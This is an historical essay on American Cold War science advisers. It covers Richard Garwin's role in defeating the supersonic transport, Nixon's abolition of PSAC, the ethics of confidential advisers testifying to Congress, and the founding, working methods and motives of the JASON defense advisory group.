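Foster's point about scientists and politics was reasonable, because several of Safeguard's critics also feared that it would start an arms race, and physicists have no special authority on how Soviet leaders will react. Teller and Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate in physics, supported the system as a first step toward a larger defense. But according to Primack and von Hippel, Teller and Wigner did not try to rebut the critics' technical objections, and Foster's own panel had not confirmed his claim.

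### Garwin and the supersonic transport

The supersonic transport (SST) was a planned airliner that would fly faster than sound. In 1963, Kennedy committed the government to paying for its development, partly because Britain and France were building Concorde. He told Congress that the government might be justified in stopping the project if engineers could not solve its technical problems, if its economics were poor, or if its sonic booms caused too much disturbance. A sonic boom is the explosive noise that people hear on the ground along the whole path of a supersonic aircraft.

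*The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes how the project was in trouble on all three counts by 1969. Boeing had won the contract with a wing that swung back in flight, but abandoned it because the machinery was too heavy. The design weight had risen from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds. The expected sonic boom in cruising flight had risen to 2 pounds per square foot, above the original limit of 1.5. In a 1964 test, the government had subjected Oklahoma City to weaker booms of 1.3 pounds per square foot, eight times a day for five months. More than a quarter of the residents polled at the end said they could not learn to live with them.

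Nixon ordered two reviews of the aircraft when he took office. One was by a committee of senior officials, whose working panels doubted its economics and called its noise intolerable. The other was by outside experts under Garwin, then a PSAC member. His report, which a list of his works kept by FAS dates to March 30, 1969, recommended ending the development contracts and withdrawing government support. In September Nixon decided to go ahead anyway, saying he wanted the United States to keep its lead in air transport.

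The White House kept both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss obtained the officials' papers that autumn, but Garwin's report stayed secret, and Congress approved the money by its usual large majority. The science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had written in March 1969 that the government should not subsidize the aircraft, but in April 1970 he told Reuss that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that Garwin's report was highly critical. When another congressman asked why he had changed his mind, DuBridge answered, "I am a soldier", and said he would support the president's decision.

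Garwin did not volunteer to testify, but several congressional committees invited him after DuBridge mentioned the report in public. He took them through the history of the contract and showed that each time Boeing missed a specification, the Federal Aviation Administration had issued an easier one. He said it was now doubtful whether the aircraft would fit on existing airfields. He did not release the report or directly contradict what officials had said.

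Garwin's best-known point concerned noise at takeoff. The SST would produce 125 decibels on the scale used for aircraft, and the limit for new subsonic jets was 108. Decibels are logarithmic, so a difference of 17 means about 50 times the acoustic power, and Garwin said that one SST would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The Transportation Department disputed this, but the technical witnesses agreed with him. His comparison was correct, although a listener would not find one SST fifty times as loud as one jumbo jet, because perceived loudness rises much more slowly than power.

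Besides answering questions, Garwin then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members of Congress who supported the project. An organizer of the opposition believed that a ninety-minute conversation with him was the main reason Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire changed his vote. In May 1970 the House approved the money by only 176 votes to 172. The Senate rejected it in December by 52 to 41, and the project officially ended four months later, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion. Only then did Garwin's report become public, after a lawsuit and pressure from Congress.

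Garwin's government service made senators and reporters pay attention to him, but he probably could not have stopped the SST without the project's many other opponents. William Shurcliff, a physicist in Boston, had campaigned against sonic booms in his spare time since 1967, using only public information. Primack and von Hippel consider him perhaps the most effective scientist in the fight. Russell Train, the administration's own head of environmental quality, testified that a fleet of SSTs might damage the upper atmosphere. Fifteen prominent economists also opposed the project. The budget was tight, and 1970 was an election year.

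Both PSAC chairmen of the period supported the SST in public, so Rigden is mistaken when he writes that the chairman publicly denounced it. DuBridge deferred to Nixon, and his successor, Edward David, campaigned for the aircraft and refused to release Garwin's report. The public critic was Garwin, an ordinary member whom the chairmen could not control.

### The end of PSAC

Later accounts disagree about whether Nixon abolished the committee in 1972 or 1973. The official documents all indicate 1973, but they describe two steps. The plan Nixon sent to Congress on January 26, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973), abolished the Office of Science and Technology from July 1 but did not name PSAC. The office had housed the adviser's staff since 1962. Nixon used a reorganization plan to close it because an earlier one had created it. Eisenhower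 had moved the committee into the White House himself, so a later president could presumably dismiss it in the same way.

The House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Federal Policy, Plans and Organization for Science and Technology* (1974) reports that Nixon did away with PSAC "at the same time" as he announced the plan. A letter of August 1974 in the Ford Library (1974) also says that he disbanded it in January 1973. The Nixon Library's guide gives July 1, 1973, as the day PSAC ceased to function, because the office closed then. Garwin remembers the date as February. Most likely, Nixon decided to end PSAC in January 1973 and whatever remained of it lapsed by July 1.

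The director of the National Science Foundation also became science adviser, and the president turned mainly to the Pentagon for advice on weapons. This arrangement lasted until Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 1976.

In his message, Nixon said that he wanted a smaller White House staff and that the agencies now had enough scientific skill of their own. He did not cite disloyalty. Closing the science office and the National Aeronautics and Space Council would save more than $2 million a year. The plan also abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness, which had not opposed him on anything comparable, so he did want to cut staff. But that does not explain why he also wanted to get rid of a committee of part-time members that cost very little. Rigden attributes the break to missile defense and the SST, while Garwin, who had reason to know, says only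 that his report "may have contributed".

By then PSAC had few powerful defenders. Research and development had fallen from 12.6 percent of federal spending in 1965 to 6.5 percent in 1974, according to the House committee. Committees in both houses of Congress reviewed Nixon's plan briefly and let it take effect. The Pentagon had wanted fewer outside critics for years. Nixon gave it the main responsibility for advice on weapons, which removed the independent check that Eisenhower had wanted after Sputnik.

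### May a confidential adviser testify against the president?

PSAC's members did not agree on what to do when they opposed the president's final decision. In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) describe the usual custom, by which advisers, like permanent officials, accept the decision quietly or leave. Primack and von Hippel reject this custom but set out the arguments that advisers gave for it.

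One argument for confidentiality was that an adviser, like a lawyer, should keep a client's secrets. The Operations Research Society of America, a professional body for analysts, had similarly told members in its guidelines to report only to the organization that sponsored a study, unless it permitted wider disclosure. Primack and von Hippel reply that a lawyer's client has an opponent, and that the president should not treat Congress and the public as opponents. This answers the comparison well, but confidentiality has another justification. A president can ask a critic for a frank opinion because he can reject it in private. If he expects to hear that opinion again in a Senate hearing, he has a reason to choose advisers who agree with him.

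Another argument was that the president was elected to weigh everything, while the scientists' role was only to inform him. DuBridge made this argument when he wrote that Nixon had taken "a more comprehensive view than any of us" could. He was right that jobs, trade and national prestige were not questions for a physicist. But the Constitution gives Congress control of spending, so it had to vote on the SST every time the program needed money. Garwin gave Congress facts it needed for that vote, about noise and a contract, and the president could still argue that prestige was worth the cost.

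Advisers also worried that if they spoke out, they would lose their influence and someone more compliant would replace them. Primack and von Hippel admit that this can happen. But they suspect that people overestimate what they will achieve later by keeping quiet now, since most advisers save their influence for an occasion that never comes.

Garwin's career is evidence against the fear that advisers who dissented in public would lose access. In July 1971, a year after his testimony, he signed a report to David on behalf of a panel led by Land. The panel had compared two ways to get satellite photographs within hours instead of waiting for capsules of film. It urged the government to drop a system that developed film on board and scanned it, and to build one with electronic cameras. In late August he and Drell secretly briefed Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. Drell had also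 publicly contradicted the Pentagon a year earlier. In September Kissinger canceled the film system and approved the electronic one, which began operating in January 1977 and became the model for later American reconnaissance satellites. Garwin was still on PSAC in 1972, when he was the only one of eighteen members to oppose ending compulsory smallpox vaccination.

The White House kept using both men because it needed what they knew. If their testimony did any damage, it was to the whole committee, including members who had kept their advice private.

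Primack and von Hippel propose that advisers have a duty to speak out when a policy seriously threatens public health and welfare, or when officials misrepresent or suppress information the public needs for a debate. The first rule is hard to apply because the adviser must judge the threat and may be wrong. Train, for example, warned mainly about water vapor from the SST's engines, but later work suggested that it mattered less than he had thought and that nitrogen oxides mattered more. The rule about misrepresentation is easier to defend. A president who keeps all his advice private can fairly ask his advisers to do the same, but Nixon's officials had sent a friendly PSAC member to the Senate, claimed the support of Panofsky and Drell, and described Garwin's report as less critical than it was. Once the officials had used the advisers' names to persuade Congress, the advisers had good grounds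 to tell Congress what they thought.

Garwin's answers to the committees that invited him meet that test easily. His television appearances and private lobbying are harder to justify, because he was campaigning against a president he still advised. York and Kistiakowsky had left their posts before they testified on missile defense. Garwin could have resigned first too, but the government would then have lost his advice on satellites.

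## How was JASON founded, and how does it work?

The alarm over Sputnik that moved PSAC into the White House also led three Princeton professors, Wheeler, Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, to propose a new national laboratory. Wheeler wrote the proposals at the urging of the other two. He later suspected that they, who had both come from Europe, wanted a native-born American to sign them. The laboratory would have needed full-time scientists, but few were willing to join, and this was part of the reason JASON came about.

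### The Princeton laboratory and Project 137

In *John Wheeler*, an interview that draws on Wheeler's correspondence, the historian Aaserud (1988) traces the plan to a letter Wheeler sent on December 11, 1957, to Killian, Rabi and other members of PSAC. The Pentagon was setting up ARPA, and Wheeler argued that the new agency needed a laboratory just as the Atomic Energy Commission needed Los Alamos and Livermore. Many physicists wanted to help, he wrote, but he could not name a place where they would have full access to information and could count on the Pentagon to act on their results. By January 1958 he had a detailed plan for something much larger than Los Alamos. An "initiation laboratory" would work on basic ideas, and several specialized laboratories would turn them into weapons and equipment. He modeled the plan on DuPont, the chemical company he had worked with on wartime reactors.

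Wheeler thought in hindsight that the army, navy and air force would have resisted a laboratory that took over some of their work. According to the minutes of an IDA board meeting in June 1958, the three Princeton professors had suggested that a small group of scientists new to military problems spend part of that summer learning about them. The services had much less reason to object to a few weeks of briefings. Wheeler could not remember whether the idea had started with his group or with Killian or York, but he saw it as a trial run for the laboratory.

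The result was Project 137, which brought 22 scientists to Washington for three weeks. The name is a physicist's joke about the number 1/137, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force, and Wheeler and Wigner each later believed he had thought of it. Goldberger, a participant, recalls in The Last Word on Nothing's *Marvin Goldberger, Always Called “Murph”* that the briefings ran from morning to night in the summer heat and that some were dreadfully dull. Another, on infecting rats with a disease and driving them toward an enemy, made the audience feel sick.

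The participants also had to come up with ideas. One was a chemical sensor modeled on an insect's sense of smell. Nicholas Christofilos, a Greek engineer, proposed a billion-dollar scheme to send messages to submerged submarines with extremely long radio waves. The navy eventually adopted a more modest version that could do little more than signal a submarine to come up for its messages. Wheeler presented 22 proposals to the secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, and then spent weeks at the Pentagon writing them up.

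The laboratory was still among the proposals. A surviving page, apparently from the report, suggests that ARPA encourage a research center modeled on Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, which provides housing for visiting scholars. York, by then the Pentagon's research director, agreed to support a center if Wheeler, Wigner and Morgenstern would give it a combined ten days a week. Morgenstern offered to work full-time for a year, and Wigner offered a day a week. Assuming a five-day week, Wheeler would have needed to work four days.

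On March 16, 1959, Wheeler told York that he could spare only one. He was studying gravity with an exceptional group of young physicists, and he did not think that work could continue if he gave it only scraps of time. He had already interrupted his research to work on the atomic bomb and then the hydrogen bomb. He told Aaserud that he had almost wished a car would run over him and break his leg, so he would not have to make the decision. Goldberger also declined to run the laboratory, and the plan lapsed.

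Younger physicists had even more to lose than Wheeler. David Katcher, who became JASON's first executive secretary, thought it would have been impossible to get most of them to leave their research for a couple of years. He adds in *Interview of David Katcher* (Aaserud, 1986) that full-time defense work might have dried them up as scientists. But people did take such jobs. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, was planning its own laboratory in Princeton at the time and had also considered Wheeler as its director. It found another director, Richard Leibler, and the laboratory opened. The Princeton professors had a harder task because they wanted leading academic physicists, who had work they preferred.

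### From a planned company to JASON

Marvin Stern, a mathematician at the missile manufacturer Convair, came away from Project 137 with a different idea. He kept meeting the same people on every defense committee. In *Interview of Marvin Stern* (Aaserud, 1987), he explains that he wanted to show the military's problems to bright young academics who had never worked on defense, and to give them no instructions. Some might find a solution, and others might find a subject for their own research. He admitted that he also hoped to get them hooked on defense work. Albert Hill, the MIT physicist who had arranged many of Project 137's briefings, introduced him to an MIT vice president with close ties to IDA, and Stern proposed the idea to IDA's president in a letter.

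Meanwhile, three theoretical physicists, Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner, were planning to form a consulting company called Theoretical Physics Incorporated. All three had taken part in Project 137, and they met again at Los Alamos in the summer of 1959. Palladium reports that they resented how much defense contractors earned from their summer consulting and wanted to cut out the middleman. Goldberger, however, remembered wanting his own generation to take over from the older advisers from Harvard and MIT, whom he respected but did not much like.

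Charles Townes, a Columbia University physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, became a vice president of IDA around this time. He and Stern flew to Los Alamos and persuaded the three to set up their group inside IDA instead. Stern doubted he could have persuaded them alone, because he lacked Townes's scientific standing with the physicists.

IDA suited the physicists well. The Pentagon had arranged for its creation in 1956 to provide civilian analysts for a group that evaluated weapons for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Stern called it a gimmick to avoid civil service pay and conditions. Katcher thought that was unfair and said its main purpose was to give visiting academics the kind of surroundings they were used to. IDA could pay professors for short periods, and working through it also removed a conflict of interest. If the physicists had owned a company, they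 would have profited from every new contract and had a reason to please their customers. At IDA their income did not depend on what they advised.

ARPA funded the group, but Katcher believed that the support of York and the research directors who followed him was essential, because they understood its purpose. Goldberger chaired the first steering committee, whose other members were Brueckner, Watson, Townes and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Bialek (2023), in *Keith Brueckner (1924–2014). A biographical memoir*, lists among the early members the physicist Freeman Dyson, the oceanographer Walter Munk and promising younger people such as Steven Weinberg, who later won a Nobel Prize. Wheeler, who had refused to commit to four days a week, became a senior adviser, as did Wigner, Bethe and Teller. Senior advisers could come to meetings when they wished.

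ARPA had called the group Project Sunrise, according to Palladium, and the members disliked the name. Mildred Goldberger, Marvin's wife, suggested Jason, after the hero of Greek myth who led the search for the golden fleece. Finkbeiner writes that Mildred thought of the advisers as golden heroes.

### A year's work

The founders wanted to work out their own questions rather than take specific ones from agencies. Bialek describes a plan in which officials would present a range of concerns and the members would draw their questions from these. Katcher, who was executive secretary for seven years, confirmed that nobody wrote formal task orders. He thought most of the subjects came from Jasons with ties to PSAC, who knew which technical uncertainties were holding up decisions at the White House. Few Pentagon officials knew enough about theoretical physics to say what a group of theorists could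 do for them. Members chose subjects for their interest first and their usefulness second, because they could rarely predict what would be useful.

This freedom later caused friction with sponsors, and the process became more formal. By 2011 sponsors were bringing questions to JASON, which had more requests than it could accept and required each question to be well defined, specific, answerable and useful. The Jasons told Finkbeiner they did not want to spend the summer "standing around admiring the problem". Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who became head of the group that autumn, planned to list keywords for each member's expertise and ask the regular sponsors which ones they needed most. Members still choose among the accepted studies, and some attend only for the ones that interest them.

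The year begins with briefings in the spring. In Katcher's time, besides the summer session, the group held two weekend meetings a year, where members heard from military officers and officials and talked with them more freely over cocktails. The Jasons had little patience for ceremony. When Munk led a group to evaluate a program at a navy laboratory, an officer began by explaining how the navy was organized, and Munk asked him to skip the organization charts. Skipping them left a two-hour gap in the tightly planned visit, and the hosts rushed to move the later briefings forward.

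The group works together for six weeks in the summer. It first alternated between the east and west coasts but later settled in La Jolla, where it works at General Atomics, a defense and energy contractor, according to SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*. Katcher found that members worked best in pairs. For larger problems, they divided up the parts and compared results later. In the early years nearly everyone had the same clearance, so members could hear about each other's studies and join one that interested them. They work mainly with equations and arguments from basic scientific principles. They occasionally do experiments, though they declined to give Finkbeiner any examples.

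Other Jasons criticize the draft reports before the sponsor sees them. For secret work, this replaces ordinary peer review. The Jasons believe that government scientists who work on classified subjects in small, isolated groups can lose touch with reality because so few outsiders can check their work. JASON's own review has a similar weakness, since the critics are colleagues whom the authors or their friends chose. But the critics come from outside the sponsoring agency and have no stake in its programs.

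The finished reports usually reach the sponsors by October. At first, it was difficult to get members to write for officials. Katcher wrote the summaries himself because no one else would, although he understood only a study's purpose and conclusions, not the physics in between. The authors made so few corrections that he suspected they had not read his drafts very carefully.

The sponsoring agency owns the report, so the Jasons cannot publish it even if the agency ignores or misrepresents it. They accepted this as a condition of the work. Katcher could not remember any member objecting to secrecy. He thought it bothered them less than one might expect of academics because they could discuss their results with each other. Much of the underlying theory was also unclassified, so they could apply some of what they learned to their university research.

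### Membership and the limits of the advice

The steering committee decides who joins. In the 1960s it had four or five members, who served as long as they were willing to give up weekends and answer Katcher's calls. A member would suggest someone, the committee would discuss the suggestion, and the group might invite the candidate for a summer. There was no fixed procedure or vote. The committee probably also asked discreetly whether the candidate would have trouble getting a clearance, and lost interest if so. This gave the government some influence over membership, although it did not choose anyone. As the group became better known, eminent scientists whom the Jasons did not think good enough began asking Katcher why they had not been invited, and he found it awkward to tell them the reason.

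IDA's administrators had to defend this system from officials who wanted fixed terms and regular rotation. Katcher thought such rules would have ruined a group that treated each member as unique. Most of the members were theoretical physicists, who could explain an idea to each other in a few words. Katcher remembered that the few attempts to bring in outsiders had gone less smoothly. JASON later gave up its contract with DARPA rather than accept three members the agency had picked.

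Stern became less enthusiastic about self-selection. He had wanted a way to keep introducing newcomers to defense problems, but when he visited a summer session within a few years of the founding, he met the same people who had started the group and wondered where the newcomers were. His complaint seems fair, because people who choose friends as colleagues can maintain high standards but may overlook good candidates they do not know.

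The Jasons refuse to advise on policy, and they do not think they can do useful work in social science, although agencies have asked for help in understanding insurgents and terrorists. In the early years, Jasons who wanted to discuss strategy could often do so on PSAC. Keeping to technical questions also made it easier for members with opposing political views to work together. Katcher said that their politics might affect which subjects they chose but never the work itself, though he left before the worst arguments over Vietnam.

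JASON's work is still partly political despite the rule against policy advice. If the Jasons find that a weapon will not work, they give its opponents a strong argument without recommending anything. They also have some say over which questions they study. But the rule helps the sponsor understand what kind of authority a report has, because the Jasons, unlike the PSAC scientists in the missile defense debate, try to limit themselves to technical findings.

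### How JASON differs from other advisers

An agency can more easily appoint its own advisory board. It can choose people who know its programs and replace them when its needs change. Finkbeiner illustrates the drawback with a hypothetical case. An agency's director wants to develop a technology that turns out not to work. His advisory board is reluctant to say so and recommends further research. The director suspects the board is being polite and takes the problem to JASON. One sponsor said that giving JASON an unworkable technology was "like throwing raw meat to a lion".

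That is weak evidence that JASON gives better advice, because the sponsors would not discuss real cases and people who keep paying for JASON's studies presumably think well of them. But the sponsors also told Finkbeiner that the Jasons were often arrogant and naive, as well as smart and reliably objective. Katcher recalled a similar complaint from IDA's full-time analysts in the 1960s, who tended to regard people who spent only a little time on a subject as superficial or indifferent to the details. Outsiders can ask questions that specialists have stopped asking, but they may also miss things that the specialists all know.

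A few groups resemble JASON more closely. Finkbeiner names the Information Science and Technology group, which advises DARPA, and Britain's Blackett Group, which advises the Ministry of Defence. Both are small groups of leading academics who work quickly. But their sponsors created them and help choose the members, who usually leave after a few years. Jasons can stay as long as they like unless the group's management asks them to quit. Joyce had belonged for 14 years when he became head, which was less than the median. He said it took that long to learn who the important people were and how things got done. Long-serving members may also remember an earlier attempt at a problem after the officials responsible for it have moved on, but rotation would bring in the new people Stern was looking for.

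The National Academy of Sciences also elects its own members, so an agency cannot fill it with supporters. Finkbeiner notes that the academy prefers unclassified studies, does no research of its own and can take years to finish a report. JASON can do new calculations on a secret program and answer within months, which makes it more useful to an official who has to decide soon. But scientists outside the government, most of whom will never see a classified JASON report, can read the academy's unclassified studies and point out mistakes.

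## Why did leading physicists give up their summers?

Six weeks with JASON took up much of the summer, when university scientists have the most time for their own research. Most of what we know about why they went comes from interviews that Aaserud recorded in 1986 and 1987, more than twenty years after the group began. The physicists could edit the transcripts, and those who had stayed in JASON had reason to remember it kindly. Two of the people he interviewed had left, so their accounts are a useful check on the others. Aaserud's *Interview of Val Fitch* (1986) is with a Princeton experimentalist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1980 and who was a member from the beginning but stopped attending after 1965. His *Interview of Richard Blankenbecler* (1987) is with a younger theorist who joined in about 1960, soon after his doctorate, and left around 1967 because of the Vietnam War.

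### Pay

JASON's daily fee to members rose from $850 in 2004 to a reported $1,200 in 2019, raising the pay for a full 30-day session from $25,500 to $36,000. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the fee barely changed in real terms.

The 2004 fee comes to $4,250 a week. To earn as much during term, a professor would have needed a nine-month salary of about $166,000, which was high for a physicist then but not unheard of for an eminent one. Members who could have drawn summer pay from a research grant gained less than the full fee, because they gave up that pay.

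Finkbeiner says industry paid ten times more, which would be $8,500 a day, or $255,000 for six weeks, but she gives no example of a Jason who earned that much. A company might pay a famous scientist $8,500 for a day's advice without wanting thirty days of it, and a computer scientist would get more such offers than an astronomer. The comparison makes it unlikely that the most marketable members came for the money, but it does not mean that a typical member gave up $229,500 every summer.

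Neither Fitch nor Blankenbecler mentioned a daily rate for the early 1960s, but budgets from the period suggest a rough upper limit. According to Palladium, York approved $250,000 to start JASON. If that was for one year, it came to about $12,500 for each of some 20 members, and it presumably had to cover travel and staff too. Marvin and Weyl's estimates of the cost and best size of a summer study imply a lower maximum, a little over $3,000 a month per member. Even if members had received all of it, they would have earned about $150 a day, or $4,500 in six weeks. Adjusted for inflation, that daily rate is close to the 2004 fee.

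A professor at a leading university in 1960 might plausibly have earned a salary of $12,000, and an extra $4,500 would not have doubled it. The physicists who, according to Palladium, more than doubled their salaries by consulting in the summer must have worked longer or found clients who paid better.

*Science Against the People*, a pamphlet by antiwar scientists in Berkeley (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), explains why some physicists might have preferred JASON. According to the pamphlet, industrial consulting paid extremely well but left scientists too far from power to influence policy. Government agencies offered more influence but paid little and restricted what their consultants could do. IDA could set its own pay and promised more freedom. If this account is right, IDA had to pay enough not to put physicists off, but it did not have to match industry.

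Blankenbecler said that JASON paid something, but never enough to be worth the trouble. He is believable because he freely told Aaserud that, as a graduate student, he had studied shock waves at the Stanford Research Institute for the pay. Fitch was just as frank about the extra year he spent at Los Alamos after the war.

### New problems and good company

Fitch's university work was in particle physics, and he found it refreshing to learn about aerodynamics and fluid mechanics. Through JASON he also learned about the Hanbury Brown–Twiss effect, a relation between the fluctuations of light arriving at two detectors, which astronomers had used to measure the width of stars. He told Aaserud that learning about these subjects made him think more broadly about his own experiments. One summer he, Leon Lederman and a Chicago physicist named Wright did an experiment at Stanford for JASON, which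 as far as he knew was the only one the group had ever done. He said "we had a great time," but would not describe the experiment in detail because he was unsure whether it was still secret.

Blankenbecler chose unfamiliar subjects on principle. Wigner had told him that a scientist should take consulting money only for work he would never do in his academic research, because otherwise he was cheating somebody. Blankenbecler therefore spent most of his time on missile defense and radar. He later worked on sonar, which he enjoyed most because it raised more questions that a physicist could tackle. He said that some members did the same work at JASON as at their universities, and he doubted that Wigner always followed the rule himself.

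The members also liked each other's company. Katcher told Aaserud that the young scientists at Project 137 had enjoyed working together so much that they wanted to continue. JASON members' families came to the summer sessions and rented houses near each other. Palladium describes children growing up like cousins and backyard plays at an annual Fourth of July party. Fitch treated his weeks with JASON as a family vacation. Decades later, members told Finkbeiner that it was like being in graduate school again.

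JASON gave Blankenbecler and Fitch colleagues they would not have had otherwise. Blankenbecler worked closely with Goldberger at Princeton, but at JASON the two joined different groups because their interests differed. Hardly any of the people Fitch worked with at Princeton were JASON members.

Giving up a summer was harder for experimentalists than for theorists. Fitch explained that experimentalists get most of their work done in the summer and find it hard to leave their equipment. He also had graduate students to supervise, and he usually managed only about three of the six weeks. For theorists, a JASON report was much like the papers they already wrote. Theorists dominated the early group partly for this reason, and partly because the founders were theorists who invited their friends.

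Fitch said the problems were interesting at first, but after a while he kept hearing "the same old jokes". When Aaserud asked whether Vietnam had influenced his decision to stop coming, Fitch agreed that it had added to his loss of interest.

### Duty after Sputnik

Wheeler later said it was hard to recapture the "sense of doom" that Americans felt when Sputnik was in orbit and they were still on the ground (quoted by Palladium). Blankenbecler, who finished his doctorate soon after the launch, joined JASON because he considered himself very patriotic. In 1987 he called this "rather naive" but insisted it had been his reason. Fitch spoke of "a certain idealism" about national defense and said JASON was essentially the only way for academic physicists to take part in it while continuing their research.

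Both men had since become disillusioned, so if hindsight had distorted their memories, they would more likely have played down their patriotism than invented it.

Britain tried for years to set up its own JASON, with help from JASON's leaders, but failed because British physicists did not want to join. Patriotism and curiosity do not explain why the idea worked in the United States and not in Britain. Palladium attributes the difference partly to a culture in which American physicists did not look down on applied science. It also points out that their universities relied on military money. The Defense Department provided more than 20 percent of the California Institute of Technology's budget in 1964, and gave MIT twelve times as much money as Caltech. Palladium does not report what terms Britain offered, so the comparison is incomplete. Still, a summer of defense work was less of a change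 for professors whose universities already did so much of it.

### The wish to restrain nuclear weapons

Katcher believed that many early Jasons joined because they wanted peace. He thought their studies of nuclear weapons were essential because practical people who do not understand what a new device will do are tempted to try it and see. He himself had come to weapons work gradually. At the start of the Second World War he helped the navy defend ships against German magnetic mines, which suited his dislike of violence. He then decided that an efficient defense, with less suffering overall, also required offensive weapons. He suspected that some of the physicists had followed a similar path.

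The work that Fitch and Blankenbecler chose fits his description. Before JASON existed, Fitch and Panofsky had designed satellite detectors that could reveal a secret nuclear test. Blankenbecler volunteered for an exercise to find out whether inspectors on the ground could do the same. By his account, the United States had insisted on inspections since 1946 without ever trying one. The organizers chose a large area of desert in the Southwest, buried a tank that slowly released radioactive material, and scattered other clues. Inspection teams tried to find them while Blankenbecler observed. The exercise ended when a helicopter crashed and killed a geologist.

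He thought the inspection exercise "a very noble enterprise" and wrote a report on it for JASON. Henry Kendall, another early member, later helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear weapons and reactor safety. After interviewing him, Aaserud had the impression that Kendall had joined JASON for essentially the same reasons that later led him to the Union's work.

Other members did not share this aim. Teller, a senior adviser, opposed a test ban, and in 1960 Dyson wrote an article against one, though he soon changed his mind. Fitch remembered a range of opinion in the group, from doves to people who nearly agreed with Teller. Missile defense, one of the group's main early subjects, could attract both people who hoped it would work and people who hoped to show that it would not. Blankenbecler looked for ways to improve the radar signals and then helped write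 a paper on how easily an enemy could defeat the system.

Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, doubts that such advisers restrained the arms race, and he calls the independent scientist who restrains the government from inside a consoling myth. In Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), an interview about his book *Strange Stability*, he says that they represented powerful military institutions and weapons contractors. They favored "strategic stability", in which neither side would be tempted to strike first even in a crisis, and dismissed disarmament as unrealistic. In his view, they "always" wanted more research to make better weapons, which also suited the institutions that employed them.

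Wilson's argument allows that the physicists were sincere, and he thinks some of them served these interests without realizing it. Some of the record supports him. Bethe and Garwin, for example, campaigned against building missile defenses, a position a scientist could hold while still supporting research on them. But "always" seems too strong, since several advisers from this circle worked to ban nuclear tests, which the weapons laboratories needed to develop new designs.

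### Prestige and a route to PSAC

Brown and colleagues also explain JASON's appeal by status, arguing that the whole plan depended on making an invitation a mark of the highest prestige. Katcher partly agreed. He told Aaserud that the group's famous names attracted others, and he thought the founders had intended this. Palladium reports that about 80 percent of the people invited to the first presentation joined. But the invitees were all friends of the founders, so it is impossible to say how many joined for the prestige and how many because a friend had asked.

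Members also enjoyed feeling that important people were listening. Blankenbecler recalled that when McNamara decided not to deploy a missile defense for the missile force, the Jasons were pleased because they believed their work had led him to the right decision. He doubted that their work had made much difference, but admitted that the belief made them feel useful.

JASON could also lead to more senior advisory work. The catalog entry for Aaserud's *Oral history interview with Marvin L. Goldberger* (1986) lists JASON as a training ground for PSAC members among the subjects discussed. Fitch, for example, learned about most of the Defense Department's major technical problems at JASON's briefings. He joined PSAC in 1970 and chaired its strategic weapons panel, as Goldberger and Drell, both Jasons, had before him. He told Aaserud that JASON had given him useful background rather than specific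 knowledge, and that it had probably helped him get chosen.

Blankenbecler's work for JASON also led to an appointment, when Panofsky brought him onto a panel advising the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency after the inspection exercise. Blankenbecler thought the other members had reached the wrong conclusion by treating successful cheating on a test ban as impossible. He believed cheating was easy for a country that did not much mind getting caught. He gave up advising the government because of the war, and his one major regret was that he could not pursue the argument.

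Neither man necessarily joined JASON to get ahead. Fitch had not been active in JASON for about five years when he joined PSAC, and he described himself as just "a name in the hat". PSAC had only eighteen seats, so most Jasons could not have expected one. Some physicists moved from PSAC to JASON instead. Garwin had served on PSAC before he took part in JASON's 1966 summer study as a new member.

The higher post could also be less satisfying. Fitch served on PSAC in its last years, when Nixon had stopped listening, and he said that giving advice in Washington then felt like pushing on strings.

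### What consulting did for academic research

Historians of scientific consulting have found that some physicists took home ideas that shaped their own research, a benefit that members tend not to mention when they talk about service. In his MIT dissertation, Wilson (2014) traces the field of nonlinear optics to a small group of government consultants who were studying laser weapons.

In ordinary light, the electric charges in a transparent material move almost exactly in proportion to the light's electric field, so the light keeps its color as it passes through. A laser can produce a field so strong that, in some crystals, their motion includes a noticeable part proportional to the square of the field. If the field varies as cos ωt, its square is ½(1 + cos 2ωt), so the crystal also gives off light at twice the original frequency. Red light can produce ultraviolet light this way. Nonlinear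 optics is the study of this and other effects of intense light on matter.

The American Institute of Physics' *Light and Shadow* (2018), a lecture announcement, names Townes and Nicolaas Bloembergen among the consultants who worked for IDA in the early 1960s on whether lasers could destroy incoming missiles. They needed to know how very intense light and matter affect each other, which few people had studied because earlier light sources were too weak. Wilson argues that the consultants founded this field through calculations and experiments they did alongside classified discussions. Bloembergen later won a Nobel Prize for his work in it.

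The laser was new, and other physicists would probably have explored these effects before long. But the consultants had a practical reason to start early, and the secret meetings brought them together with others interested in the same questions.

Particle physicists gained less for their own research. Neither Fitch nor Blankenbecler published anything in the open literature from his JASON work, and Blankenbecler, following Wigner's rule, had kept that work separate from his research. Goldberger and Watson did publish a paper on the Hanbury Brown–Twiss effect that grew out of their work for the group. Whether consulting changed a physicist's research seems to have depended on how close his field was to the military problem. For someone like Bloembergen, consulting could provide the subject of a career, which was worth far more than the daily fee.

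### Members who declined or left

James Cronin, who shared the Nobel Prize with Fitch, turned down an invitation to join JASON, but Fitch did not say why. About a fifth of the people invited to the first presentation also stayed out, and their reasons would best test the members' own account. The physicists who left are easier to trace. Fitch remembered Francis Low as the first to become disaffected. Brueckner, one of the founders, left in 1966, according to the American Institute of Physics. SNAC's *Oral history interview with Sam B. Treiman* (1986) records that Treiman, another founding member, left in 1968 and came back in 1979. Several others resigned over Vietnam.

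Fitch also noticed that members with more dovish views tended to drop out earlier. The physicists who stayed were therefore not a fair sample of those who had joined, and their recollections may understate how many came hoping to restrain the arms race and overstate how rewarding the average member found the work. Panofsky adds that Jasons were generally not eager to talk about the group.

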